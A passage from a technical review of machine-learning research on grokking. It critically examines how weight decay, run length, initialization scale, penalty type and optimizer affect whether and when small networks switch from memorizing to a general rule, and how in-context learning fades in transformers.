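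An exponent below 1 for the total training time is compatible with a delay proportional to 1/λ, because the total includes the time needed to memorize. Verma found that the total time to generalize varied as (λ − 0.0158)^(−0.757), and Kataria found λ^(−0.64). In the norm-separation sweep, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 multiplied the total time by six and the delay by twelve, because at λ = 1 more than half of the total was spent on memorizing. Kataria's fit also leaves out the runs that had not generalized when training ended. Many of these had weak decay, so leaving them out makes the slope look flatter than it is. The first-passage paper's fit to the delay itself gives an exponent of 1.26 ± 0.21.

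The formula fits changes in the learning rate less well. It treats η and λ alike, so lowering η twentyfold should make generalization take about twenty times as long. In the norm-separation paper, with λ = 1 throughout, it took about 120 times as long, rising from 840 steps at η = 0.002 to 100,350 at η = 0.0001. Truong and colleagues count this as support for their law because a straight line fits the times against 1/η with an R² of 0.92. But the fitted line, about 10.6/η − 10,700, gives a negative time at η = 0.001, where the networks took 1,760 steps.

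In the first-passage experiments, the time did grow as 1/η, with an exponent of 1.02 ± 0.08. Those runs used all the training data in every update, while the norm-separation runs used batches of 512. If gradient noise helps a network leave the memorizing solution, lowering η would weaken this effect in the norm-separation runs but not in the first-passage runs, which matches the results. The training fraction also differed, so the comparison only hints at this explanation.

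The formula also fails to explain differences between tasks. Under the same settings, the delay was 3,320 steps for multiplication modulo 97 and 950 for addition. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the larger norm required to memorize a multiplication table. The logarithm of the norm ratio is larger for multiplication, at 3.2 instead of 2.6, but that accounts for a delay only 1.2 times as long, not the measured 3.5 times.

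### The critical norm

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network's weight norm must fall to a particular value before the network can generalize. They used a two-layer MLP trained on modular addition. In ordinary training, the norm at the moment of generalization varied little with the training fraction or learning rate. For modulus 59, it stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training fraction rose from 30% to 65%. With weight decay λ = 3, it stayed between 48.7 and 49.1 across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to generalize changed sevenfold. The norm was lower with stronger weight decay, at about 63 for λ = 0.3, 55 for λ = 1 and 49 for λ = 3.

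They then rescaled the weights after every step to keep the norm at a fixed multiple ρ of this critical norm. The networks generalized at whatever norm they were held at, but the time they needed grew as e^(αρ), with α about 7.5. Holding the norm 10% above the critical value roughly doubles the time. A single rescaling during training had little effect, because the norm soon returned to its usual course. The critical norm is thus the norm a freely trained network happens to have when it generalizes, and a network can generalize above it if training lasts long enough.

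An experiment in the first-passage paper does not show whether some networks never generalize or only do so very late. Truong and colleagues froze the norm of three networks at the point of memorization and switched off weight decay in three others. None of the six generalized within 30,000 steps, whereas all three ordinary runs did so within about 4,000. But the frozen networks had more than twice the norm at which the ordinary ones generalized. Judging by the results with a fixed norm, their delay could be far longer than 30,000 steps.

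These findings suggest that under weak decay, the norm may level off well above the value at which networks usually generalize, because the loss gradients balance the decay there. The delay formula doesn't account for such a plateau, which could make the delay grow much faster than 1/λ. A run lasting many weight-decay times could then still end before the network switches to the general rule, even though it would eventually do so.

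The exponential law holds only for some networks and a limited range of norms. When the researchers held the norm more than about 25% above the critical value, the time grew more slowly than the law predicts. For a small attention model, α was about 15. The effect also changes in networks with layer normalization, which rescales internal signals so that the overall size of the weights matters less. Most language models use some form of layer normalization.

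### Run length in weight-decay times

Whether a reported boundary marks a change in the algorithm a network ends up using depends on how much decay each run had time to apply. The sweeps can be compared using ηλT, the product of learning rate, weight decay coefficient and number of training steps, which measures the length of a run in weight-decay times. If weight decay alone shrank the norm, a network whose squared norm has to fall by a factor of 7 to 10 would need an ηλT of about 1.

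Verma doesn't say how long the runs in the main sweep lasted. Several later runs lasted 10,000 epochs, or about 95,000 updates. They covered two sizes of transformer on four operations, as well as an MLP, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time) and Mamba (a newer type that also reads in sequence).

| Sweep | λ | Run length in weight-decay times | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
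| Truong and colleagues, one-layer transformer | 0.01 | 0.15 | None generalized |
| Truong and colleagues, one-layer transformer | 0.1 | 1.3 when they generalized | All generalized |
| Verma, small transformer | 0.0077 | 0.7 | Critical value |
| Verma, larger transformer | 0.0128 | 1.2 | Critical value |
| Verma, Mamba | 0.0144 | 1.4 | Critical value |
| Verma, LSTM | 0.0365 | 3.5 | Critical value |
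| Verma, MLP | 0.0511 | 4.9 | Critical value |
| Kataria, MLPs | 0.1 | 15 to 450, depending on η | Under 60% generalized |

Short training runs can explain the failures in the norm-separation sweep. At λ = 0.01 and below, training stopped after 15,000 steps. The delay at λ = 0.1 was about 12,100 steps, so if the delay is proportional to 1/λ, it would be about 121,000 steps at λ = 0.01, which is eight times the length of the run, and 80 times the length at λ = 0.001. Truong and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a norm gap, because the squared norm at the end was still close to its value at memorization. But that is only the norm at step 15,000, and longer training could have lowered it further. At λ = 0.01 it had already fallen from 14,686 to 11,877, roughly as much as one would expect from such weak decay in that time.

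Verma's critical values for transformers lie close to one weight-decay time, as the delay formula would predict. The main sweep also fits this explanation. Extrapolating from 1,090 epochs at λ = 0.1 gives about 6,900 epochs at λ = 0.0158, so runs of roughly that length would produce the reported threshold. In a separate experiment at λ = 0.015, just below the supposed critical value, all ten unmodified networks generalized. If 0.0158 were a property of the task, only about half should have. In the later transformer sweep, 7 of 40 networks generalized even at λ = 0.003. The small transformer's critical value in that sweep was 0.0077, and its confidence interval does not overlap with the main sweep's. Verma attributes the difference to the mix of tasks and the choice of strengths, but longer runs would have the same effect.

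The higher values for the MLP may reflect slower shrinkage. In Kataria's runs, the median norm at generalization was 42% of the norm at memorization. Decay alone would shrink the norm this much in 0.87 weight-decay times, but the first-passage paper measured an MLP shrinking at 21% of that rate, which would take about 4.1. Verma's critical value corresponds to 4.9. The agreement is only approximate because the calculation combines three different setups, but the MLP's boundary does not require a change in which algorithm the network would eventually use.

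Kataria's boundary is harder to explain by delay, because even the shortest runs at λ = 0.1 lasted 15 weight-decay times. But some delays in this sweep were long. One configuration, with 30% of the data, η = 0.003 and λ = 0.3, took about 11,000 steps on average, or 10 weight-decay times. Kataria also notes that at λ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, chance could decide whether a network generalized within the 150,000 steps. Such a network is probably near the end of its delay when training stops. At η = 0.03 and the same λ, a run lasts 450 weight-decay times, so ordinary delay cannot account for a failure.

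The interpretation depends on which runs failed. Failures at the lowest learning rate would suggest that the runs were too short. Failures at the highest would suggest another cause, such as the long wait at a high norm described above, the instability that made 28 runs diverge at high η and low λ, or a stable memorizing solution, as Kataria conjectures. Rounding errors could not stop these networks permanently, because weight decay would keep shrinking the logits until the loss rose above zero again. More than half the networks may have generalized at λ = 0.1, so weak decay does not rule out generalization there, as it would if the strict form of Kataria's conjecture were true.

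None of these sweeps changed only the length of the runs, although that would be the clearest test.

### Retraining on less data

Varma and colleagues took networks that had already generalized and continued training them on a subset of the same data, at different strengths of weight decay. The networks already got every example in the subset right, and none of the examples contradicted the rule they had learned. The networks nevertheless stopped generalizing when the subset was below the critical dataset size, as the circuit-efficiency theory predicts.

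Test accuracy fell sharply while the networks continued to fit their training data, an effect Varma and colleagues call *ungrokking*. The final test accuracy depended on the size of the dataset but not on λ, the strength of weight decay. Of these two factors, only dataset size changed which of the two algorithms the networks ended up using.

Short training runs cannot easily explain this result. Ungrokking also takes longer under weaker decay, so if training had stopped too soon, the weakly decayed networks would have kept more of their test accuracy. If the thresholds in the sweeps arose because weak but non-zero decay favours memorization on large datasets, generalizing networks retrained with weak decay should lose the rule at dataset sizes where strongly decayed ones keep it. Varma and colleagues saw no such shift, but their result covers only the strengths they tried, on data with correct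 labels, which both algorithms can fit equally well.

Close to the critical size, some networks generalize only partially, like the one that ended at 83% test accuracy. Varma and colleagues call this *semi-grokking*. These networks might have settled into a stable mixture of two circuits, or they might still be switching from one to the other. The switch should be slow near the critical size, because both circuits need a similar norm and weight decay favours one only slightly. If the networks are still switching, stronger decay or a longer run would turn some of these partial results into full generalization. In an experiment of fixed length, λ would then appear to affect which circuit wins, even if it only affected how fast the network switched.

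The starting point also matters in this range, because networks that start with the general rule can keep it with less data than randomly initialized networks need to learn it. A network's history may therefore determine which algorithm it uses, at least over the length of the experiments.

The sweeps suggest that the amount of training data also has a large effect on timing. In Kataria's fit, the time to generalize varies as D^(−2.04), where D is the fraction of the table used for training. Doubling the data speeds up generalization by a factor of 4.1, about as much as a tenfold increase in weight decay (λ), which gives a factor of 4.4. Weight decay matters less when data is plentiful. Doubling the width of the network shortens the time by a factor of only 1.2.

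### Too much weight decay

Very strong weight decay can change the outcome in ways that longer training does not fix. In the norm-separation sweep, the networks at λ = 5 never fitted their training data, so they never had a memorizing solution to move away from. This over-regularization corresponds to the collapsed solution in Verma's theorem.

The results at λ = 2 are less clear. Truong and colleagues attribute the seven failures to the loss of the norm gap, since the squared norm was about 600 both at memorization and at the end of training. But the generalizing networks at λ = 1 had a squared norm of 266, so the norm could still have fallen. The three networks that generalized at λ = 2 took 43,667 steps on average, and training lasted at most 50,000 steps, so some of the other seven might have generalized with more training. If so, raising λ from 1 to 2 made the switch about twenty times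 slower, whereas the delay formula predicts a faster switch.

The upper limit on weight decay varies between architectures at least as much as the lower one. Verma's four-layer transformer generalized at λ = 2 in 83 epochs, or about 800 updates, and nearly all of Kataria's MLPs generalized at λ = 3. A strength that works well on a small network can also be too high for a larger one. At λ = 1, Verma's networks with 0.82 million parameters generalized reliably, but those with 85 million had collapsed by epoch 3,000, with identical patterns in all their attention heads.

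### Networks that lose the rule again

So far a longer run has seemed the safest way to find out which algorithm wins. But some networks generalize, keep the rule for thousands of epochs and then lose it on the same training data. Verma trained 20 networks for 20,000 epochs, or about 190,000 updates, with five seeds at each of four strengths:

| λ | Run length in weight-decay times | Networks that still generalized at the end |
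|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 4 of 5 |
| 1 | 190 | 3 of 5 |
| 2 | 380 | 4 of 5 |

Four failures are too few to support Verma's conclusion that collapse is concentrated at higher strengths. If λ made no difference, all four would still fall outside the λ = 0.1 group in about 28% of such experiments. And if collapse depends on the number of weight-decay times a network is trained for, the networks at λ = 0.1 may not have been trained for long enough to collapse.

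In the run that Verma followed most closely, at λ = 1, test accuracy fell to 46% by epoch 20,000. The attention heads had become similar, diverged after the network generalized, and then become almost identical again. This resembles the collapse at λ = 10, although 46% is far above the 1% expected from guessing. Continued decay may have damaged the general circuit without replacing it, or a memorizing circuit may have taken over again. Training accuracy would help distinguish these explanations, because it would fall in the first case and stay near 100% in the second.

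Verma compares these runs with the late collapse that Prakash and Martin reported in February 2026 in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. They describe the collapse as a third phase, after memorization and generalization. They diagnose it from the spectra of the weight matrices, which become heavy-tailed, meaning that a few directions are much stronger than the rest. In a follow-up paper they treat it as a form of overfitting. In Verma's run the heavy tails were already present by epoch 500, when the network had only just generalized, so they were not a specific sign of the later collapse.

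Most other sweeps could not have detected such a reversal. In the norm-separation paper, Truong and colleagues usually stopped training soon after a network generalized. They describe the general solution as stable because five networks kept it for another 5,000 steps at λ = 1. Those steps amount to only five weight-decay times, whereas the network that Verma followed at λ = 1 had trained for well over a hundred when its accuracy collapsed.

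## Experiments on timing, starting point, kind of penalty and optimizer

The sweeps kept weight decay constant within each run, so they cannot show whether a network's early history matters. To test for path dependence, researchers take two networks with different training histories and then train both under identical conditions. If the networks still end up with different solutions, the outcome depends on their history as well as on the settings. The solutions may use different algorithms, or the same algorithm carried out by different circuits.

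### Weight decay for part of a run

In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) switched weight decay on for only part of training. The task has 16 symbols and eight operations, each a random rearrangement of the symbols. The network receives a symbol and two operations and must return the result of applying the operations to the symbol in order. It trains on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of operations and is tested on the other 19. A network can memorize each pair separately, or it can learn the eight operations and apply them in sequence, which also works for new pairs.

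With constant decay, small two-layer transformers generalized only in a narrow band of strengths. These are averages over eight seeds:

| λ | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.0003 | 0.68 |
| 0.001 | 0.93 |
| 0.003 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 |

Ali then confined the decay to 5,000 of 20,000 steps and made it four times as strong, at λ = 0.004, so that the total stayed the same as with λ = 0.001 throughout. With three seeds each, the results were:

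| Steps with weight decay | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| 0 to 5,000 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.93 |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.74 |
| All, at λ = 0.001 | 0.91 |

Ali concludes that the network settles on memorizing or reasoning during a critical window, and that weight decay outside this window has essentially no effect. This fits poorly with the finding that weight decay applied only in the last 5,000 steps, after 15,000 steps without it, still brought most of the improvement. The network had therefore not yet settled on memorizing for good. The run also ended when the decay did, so a longer run might have brought the rest of the improvement.

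The early boundary is puzzling too. When Ali started the window at step 400 instead of step 0, accuracy rose from 0.15 to 0.93, although the two windows share 4,600 of their 5,000 steps. In Ali's theory, decay in the first few hundred steps should be harmless because it shrinks both circuits equally, but here it seems to have cancelled the benefit of the 4,600 steps that followed.

A simpler explanation is that the decay was too strong for a new network. A strength of 0.004 is above the range in which constant decay works. It may have kept a randomly initialized network from learning much, while a network already trained for 400 steps could tolerate it. After the decay stopped at step 5,000, the rest of the run would have been training without decay, which ends in memorization. An early window at λ = 0.001 would test this explanation.

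On either explanation, the early and middle windows produced networks with different algorithms, even though both trained without decay for the last 10,000 steps. The outcome therefore depended on the training path. But without decay, little pushes a memorizing network toward the general rule, and the result from the late window suggests that turning decay back on would remove much of the difference.

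The advantage of a window over constant decay is less certain. In a repeat of the AdamW comparison, constant decay reached only 0.77, so three seeds are too few to rank the two. The gap was wider with SGD, where a middle window reached 0.99 and constant decay reached 0.52. It was also wider in four-layer networks, where the window reached about 0.50 and constant decay about 0.15.

Ali's weight-decay strengths are also hard to compare with those in other papers. The published update multiplies the decay by the learning rate of 0.003, so a full run at λ = 0.001 lasts only 0.06 weight-decay times and shrinks a parameter by about 6%. So little decay seems unlikely to decide the outcome, and ten times as much seems unlikely to ruin it. If the code leaves out the learning rate, the run lasts 20 weight-decay times, which is much more plausible.

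On addition modulo 67, Ali found no critical window. The network generalized at about step 700 with constant weight decay, and at about step 3,500 when decay was applied only between 10% and 60% of the run. Accuracy was nearly perfect in both cases, so on this task timing changed only how soon the network generalized. Part of the delay was the wait for decay to begin.

### Short pulses and loss barriers

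Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, came closer to a clean test of path dependence because they restored the original weight decay after each change. Their networks learned to tell whether two numbers have the same parity (both even or both odd), to find the parity of three relevant bits among 50, or to add modulo 67. Each network grokked after a long plateau at chance test accuracy.

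During this plateau, Lin and Wang saved the complete state of training every 25 epochs and started ten branches from each saved state. Each branch raised or lowered λ by 0.05 to 0.25 for 500 epochs, then returned it to its original value, which was 5, 1.5 or 2 depending on the task. The 70 original runs produced 239,260 branches. Every update used all the training data, so branches from the same state differed only in the temporary change in λ.

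If weight decay only moves a network along a fixed route, at a speed proportional to λ, then a pulse that raises λ from 5 to 5.25 for 500 epochs should move the network as far as 25 extra epochs at λ = 5 would. The network should therefore generalize about 25 epochs sooner, and halving the increase in λ should halve that effect.

Late in the plateau, the branches showed this kind of order. Larger increases in decay brought generalization forward by more, larger decreases delayed it by more, and the shifts were nearly linear in the size of the pulse. Earlier pulses also shifted the timing, but the shifts had no stable relation to the size or direction of the pulse. In one same-parity run, the order appeared at around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, when test accuracy was still at chance, and it took until about epoch 9,600 for test accuracy to reach 95%.

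To find out whether a pulse also changed the destination, Lin and Wang measured a *loss barrier*. Let θ_A be the parameters of the original network when it first reaches 95% test accuracy, and θ_B those of the branch at the same accuracy. Mixing them gives a straight line of networks:

θ(s) = (1 − s)·θ_A + s·θ_B

They computed the test loss at 51 evenly spaced values of s from 0 to 1. The barrier is the largest amount by which this loss exceeds a straight line between the losses at the two ends:

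B = max over s of [ L(θ(s)) − (1 − s)·L_A − s·L_B ]

If the two networks have losses of 0.1 and 0.2 and the network halfway between them has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is at least 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75.

In the same-parity task, early pulses could lead to a solution separated by a large barrier, but the barriers fell sharply at about the time the ordered responses appeared. Later pulses therefore mostly changed when the network generalized rather than which solution it reached. The other two tasks showed the same trend late in training, although in modular addition the barriers were low well before the responses became ordered.

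To address the objection that late pulses had less time to take effect, Lin and Wang compared pulses only 500 epochs apart, on either side of the change. In three runs, the earlier pulses sent training in visibly different directions over the next few thousand epochs, while the later ones hardly did.

These barriers are better evidence of different circuits than of different algorithms. The networks at both ends of the straight line have 95% test accuracy, so both probably use the general rule. A barrier can appear even between two networks that compute exactly the same function, because if they have the same neurons in a different order, averaging their parameters mixes unrelated neurons and can ruin the result. A curved path between the same two networks might also avoid the barrier.

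The branches that failed to generalize bear more directly on the choice of algorithm. In some same-parity runs, many branches had not reached 95% by epoch 40,000, or 200 weight-decay times, so ordinary delay is an unlikely explanation. A change in λ of at most 5%, lasting 500 epochs, may have left these networks memorizing permanently, or the strong decay may have damaged them. Training accuracy would help distinguish these two explanations. Lin and Wang could not calculate a time shift or a barrier for such branches, so their main results exclude them.

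The starting parameters had a large effect in this task even without pulses. Of 1,000 runs with the same settings and training data, only 177 had at least 95% test accuracy after 10,000 epochs. For the main analysis, Lin and Wang chose 30 runs with a long plateau and a clear jump in accuracy. They selected the three-bit runs in a similar way, but used all 16 modular-addition runs.

### Competition among frequencies

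The Fourier algorithm works with many different sets of frequencies, which makes modular addition a good place to watch circuits compete. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, trained networks to add modulo 59. Each number n enters the network as a list of 128 adjustable values E_n, called its embedding, which starts out random. Random values contain a little of every frequency, so all 29 possible frequencies are present at the start. The *signal* of frequency k is the squared size of

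F_k = Σ e^(−2πikn/59) · E_n

where the sum runs over all 59 numbers. By the end of training, usually only three to five frequencies still had a substantial signal.

A frequency's starting signal helped to predict whether it would survive. Ding and colleagues took ten random embeddings and trained with each of them 50 times, varying the rest of the network and the choice of training examples. The correlation between a frequency's starting signal and its survival rate was 0.85. When they directly made one frequency's signal much stronger than the rest, that frequency survived nearly every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did.

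Frequencies whose signal held up best in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier using the starting signal and its change over those steps separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. However, if three to five of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that every frequency will die out is correct 83% to 90% of the time.

To describe the competition, they first tried equations modelled on the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. In these equations, the growth of one population depends on products of population sizes, because animals of different species have to meet to affect each other. With signals in place of populations, the fit was almost perfect, but each frequency's equation had 435 product terms. When Ding and colleagues used the fitted equations to calculate a whole course of training, the errors quickly built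 up. A linear equation worked better:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j α_ij · x_j + b_i

Here x_i is the signal of frequency i, α_ij is the influence of frequency j on it, and b_i is a constant. The equation still fit well with most of the influences forced to zero. Some of the remaining influences were positive, so certain frequencies helped each other. The equation covers only the first 1,000 steps, after which weight decay dominates.

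The linear equation also allows other frequencies or the constant to raise a signal from zero. In the classic ecological equations, an extinct species stays extinct because every term in its growth contains its own population. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one frequency at the start, others returned and the network ended up with four. Networks that started with the two strongest frequencies kept only those two, but networks that started with two random ones ended up with at least three.

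Under the same settings, different starting values led to different sets of frequencies, which is path dependence in the circuit. The general method of adding by angles stayed the same.

Without weight decay, all the frequencies remained and the network did not generalize. As the weight decay coefficient λ rose from zero, fewer frequencies survived. But at a learning rate of 0.01, a run of 30,000 steps lasts only about one weight-decay time at λ = 0.003. At smaller λ, the surplus frequencies may not have had time to fade.

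### The scale of the starting parameters

The overall size of the starting parameters matters as well as their pattern. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain this through how far training has to move the parameters. Suppose we multiply a network's output by a large number α. Tiny changes in the parameters are then enough to fit the training data, and the network behaves almost like its linear approximation around the starting point w₀:

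f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Training in this state is called *lazy*, because the network keeps the internal features it started with and only changes how it combines them. If those features do not suit the task, the network fits the training data without generalizing. It generalizes later if it leaves the lazy state and develops new features.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on a task where the answer is the square of one hidden combination of the inputs. To learn it, a network with D inputs needs on the order of D² examples if its features are fixed, but only on the order of D if they can adapt. With a number of examples between these two amounts, they could lengthen the delay with a large α or remove it with a small one, changing nothing else. These runs used no weight decay, and the parameter norm grew. Larger starting weights had the same effect as a larger α. In their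 two-layer network, doubling the weights was roughly equivalent to multiplying the output by four.

Changing α also lengthened or removed the delay in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. In the squares task, however, a larger α made the final solution worse as well as lengthening the delay. The loss function could explain this difference. With squared error, a lazy network can reach zero loss, and without weight decay, training then stops changing it. With cross-entropy, the logits keep growing and eventually move the network out of the lazy state. The starting scale can therefore determine the final solution under squared error, but may only set the length of the delay under cross-entropy.

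Very small starting weights can slow the general circuit. In Ali's simplified model of the symbol task, this circuit multiplies two sets of weights, so it learns slowly when both start small, as in the simulation by Varma and colleagues. If the starting weights have scale γ, the general circuit grows at a rate proportional to γ², while the memorizing circuit's rate does not depend on γ. Reducing γ from 1.1 to 0.5 should therefore slow the general circuit almost fivefold. In Ali's experiments, all 12 networks with γ = 1.1 generalized well, but only eight of 12 with γ = 0.5 got more than half of the new pairs right.

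Ali attributes the four failures to unlucky starting values, because the general circuit should need only about 640 steps to reach half its final size at γ = 0.5. But that figure appears to be measured in steps times learning rate. Dividing it by the learning rate of 0.003 gives more than 200,000 steps, ten times the length of the run. So the four networks may just have needed more training, and we can't tell from these runs whether the starting scale changed their final algorithm.

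### Other penalties

Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues compared weight decay with two other penalties:

| Penalty | What it adds up | Solutions it favours |
|---|---|---|
| L2 (weight decay) | Squares of the weights | Small weights, often spread over many inputs |
| L1 | Absolute values of the weights | Few non-zero weights |
| Nuclear norm | Singular values of a weight matrix | Few independent patterns (low rank) |

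A model with two weights shows how the kind of penalty can change the solution. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and answer 2. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 fit. Among these, the L2 penalty (the sum of squares) is smallest at (0.4, 0.8), while the L1 penalty (the sum of absolute values) is smallest at (0, 1), which returns the second number. For the new inputs 5 and 1, the L2 solution gives 2.8 and the L1 solution gives 1. If the intended rule is to return the second number, only the L1 solution implements it.

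Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues did the same on a larger scale. The task was to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them non-zero, from 30 measurements, each a weighted sum of the numbers. With a weak L1 penalty, the model soon fitted the measurements with a wrong list and found the right one much later. With an L2 penalty, it could not recover the list, however large or small its starting values were. When they were large, the test error still fell suddenly long after the model had fitted the measurements. But it fell only because the weights had shrunk, and it levelled off far from zero, so a late drop in test error does not prove that a model has found the rule.

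The choice between L1 and L2 changes which algorithm the network ends up using here, and more training would not reverse this. Each penalty has its own best solution, which training should approach from any starting point, so the difference is not path dependence.

Penalty strength mainly affected timing. For a wide class of penalties, the second phase provably takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηβ), where β is the penalty strength. The weight-decay time scales the same way. Strength has a smaller effect on accuracy. The error that remains at the end grows in proportion to ηβ, so a weaker penalty takes longer but leaves less error.

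A network's structure can make one penalty act like another. Suppose an effective weight w is the product of two parameters a and b. The smallest value of (a² + b²)/2 that still gives ab = w is |w|, so weight decay on a and b acts as an L1 penalty on w. Similarly, weight decay on two matrices that the model multiplies together acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. This would explain why ordinary weight decay recovered the three-pattern table in Boursier and colleagues' experiment, even though an L2 penalty applied directly to a table's entries cannot fill in missing ones. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues found that deeper linear networks can recover sparse or low-rank solutions with no explicit penalty.

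Networks trained on addition modulo 97 generalized under all three penalties, but took longer when the penalty was weaker. Under L1, the ordinary parameter norm rose even as the network generalized. These comparisons measured accuracy and norms, so they don't show whether the three penalties produced the same circuits.

Lin and Wang repeated their pulse experiment with the L1 version of this task. Again, before test accuracy rose, brief increases in the penalty began to speed up generalization and brief decreases began to delay it. Larger changes in the penalty consistently produced larger shifts only later, close to the point of generalization. The test-loss barriers stayed near zero for most of the plateau, so the pulses seem to have affected when the network generalized much more than which solution it reached.

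### The optimizer

The two networks in which Sager and colleagues found about 154 and 254 effective neurons belong to a wider comparison of learning rules on addition modulo 31. A learning rule combines a method for computing each neuron's learning signal with an optimizer that turns these signals into updates. To measure circuit size, they used the strength a_j of each neuron's outgoing connections:

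effective number of neurons = (Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j²

Four neurons with strengths 1, 1, 0 and 0 count as two, and four equally strong neurons count as four.

Every optimizer that led to generalization produced the same kind of Fourier computation, but the size of the circuit varied. With Adam, the circuit used 154 of 256 neurons. With seven other optimizers, including RMSProp, Muon and Shampoo, it used between about 120 and 157. With Nero, which rescales the gradient separately for each neuron, it used about 252.

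The difference comes from the balance between learning and decay in each neuron. In these networks, which used the coupled L2 penalty, a neuron fades if its gradient is small compared with its decay term. Making the gradients equally large kept all the neurons in use, and so did adjusting each neuron's decay to match its gradient instead. Changing the overall strength of decay and the learning rate had much less effect, with circuit sizes between about 136 and 161.

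After fitting the training data, the networks took about 500 to 650 epochs to generalize with the LARS optimizer and 12,200 to 13,100 with Shampoo. The comparison is not entirely fair, since LARS ran at fifty times the learning rate. Still, a Shampoo run stopped at 10,000 epochs would have looked like permanent memorization.

Networks trained with four of the rules fitted the training data but did not generalize within 15,000 epochs. One rule was sign-SGD, which keeps only the sign of each gradient. Two others send learning signals back through fixed random connections. The fourth, constructed by Sager and colleagues, adds a fixed push at right angles to the gradient. Given Shampoo's delay, failure to generalize within 15,000 epochs would alone be weak evidence that these rules lead to a different outcome.

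These failures could plausibly last, though, because weight decay normally removes weight in directions that do not affect the training answers, but a persistent push that is not part of the loss gradient can keep it there. In the networks that failed, the norm of this unneeded weight ended between 26 and 135, compared with averages of 5.3 to 8.5 for the rules that generalized. When Sager and colleagues replaced the fixed push with a new random one at every step, or let it fade as the training loss fell, the networks did generalize. A learning rule may therefore be able to change which algorithm a network ends up using, but longer runs are needed to confirm this.

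Circuit size seems to depend more on the current learning rule than on a network's history. When Sager and colleagues let a standard network generalize and then switched to equal gradients, its effective size rose to more than 243 neurons within 300 epochs, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, however, the starting values had a lasting influence on which frequencies the circuit used. Neither the switch to equal gradients nor the starting values changed the algorithm itself.

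Differences between circuits can still affect later training. When Sager and colleagues retrained the addition networks on subtraction, those with the smaller circuit took 640 epochs on average to reach 90% test accuracy, compared with 1,540 for those with the larger circuit and 1,410 for new networks. Much of the advantage of the networks with the smaller circuit came from their nearly unused neurons, which were available for the new task.

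## Experiments on learning from context against memorizing labels

In grokking, a network memorizes first and may learn a general rule later. On some other tasks, transformers begin with the flexible strategy of learning from context and later replace it with memorizing labels, so longer training makes them less general. Weight decay can help or harm learning from context, depending on which parameters it shrinks.

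### Two ways to label a drawing

A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters, which is called *in-context learning*. In *in-weights learning*, the model recalls an answer that training has stored in its parameters. If a prompt shows a symbol with the label 7 and then shows the symbol again, the model can copy the 7 from the prompt. It can also recall the 7 from its parameters if the symbol appeared with that label often enough in training.

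In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a task that a network can solve either by learning from context or by memorizing labels. They used 1,600 handwritten characters, with 20 drawings of each, and gave every character a fixed number as its label. A training sequence shows eight labelled drawings and asks for the label of a ninth. Three of the eight show the same character as the ninth, so the network can find a match and copy its label. Another three show a single different character, so copying the most common label is not enough. The network can also memorize the labels, since they never change.

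Separate tests measure in-context and in-weights learning. The in-context test shows the network four drawings of each of two characters, with the labels 0 and 1 randomly assigned to the characters. Memorized labels don't help, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. The in-weights test leaves the character to be labeled out of the prompt's examples, so the network has to answer from its parameters.

### In-context learning that fades

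An earlier study of the same task had stopped after 500,000 steps, when in-context learning was still improving. Singh and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the in-context test peaked and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the in-weights test gradually rose. Training loss fell throughout and training accuracy was 100%, so a developer watching only those figures would have missed the change.

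The network almost never saw the same sequence twice, because the drawings can form more than 10²⁷ sequences and 50 million training steps use only 1.6 billion. But the same 32,000 drawings appeared repeatedly with the same labels, so the network had many chances to memorize each drawing's label.

Learning from context also faded when the researchers replaced the drawings with word representations from language models. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on the fading. Using more characters slowed it, probably because each character then appeared less often. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports a slow decline in learning from context on another artificial classification task.

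In-context learning and memorizing labels both give the right answers, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why training would favour memorizing. Singh and colleagues suggest that in-context learning leaves a slightly higher loss because it can't match examples perfectly. Two drawings of the same character differ, and attention always leaves some weight on the wrong examples.

They then added an L2 penalty. At moderate strengths, in-context accuracy no longer declined during the training run. Above 0.0001 the decline returned, but in-weights accuracy stayed at zero. They concluded that the penalty was too strong at those values, much as very strong weight decay stops networks from learning modular addition. They used Adam with the penalty in the loss, so these strengths are not comparable with the AdamW values in the modular-arithmetic sweeps.

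In some of the runs with a moderate penalty, in-weights accuracy rose a little and then fell. If the penalty had only delayed the switch to in-weights learning, accuracy should have kept rising, though more slowly. The fall suggests that the penalty reversed the direction of change. Singh and colleagues infer that the in-context circuit needs a smaller norm than the in-weights circuit, which would make it more efficient.

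If in-context learning always fits the data slightly worse than memorizing labels, the size of λ can matter, as it does with wrongly labelled data. In that case, the penalty favours in-context learning only when λ is above the lower crossing. The evidence for such a crossing is limited, because each setting had only two seeds and a slow enough decline could look flat.

### Decay on one part of the network

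A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the prompt, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Singh and colleagues applied weight decay to one kind of layer at a time. In-context learning still faded with decay on the attention layers, but it faded much less with decay on the MLP layers. Decay on the image encoder, which turns each drawing into a list of numbers, also reduced the fading.

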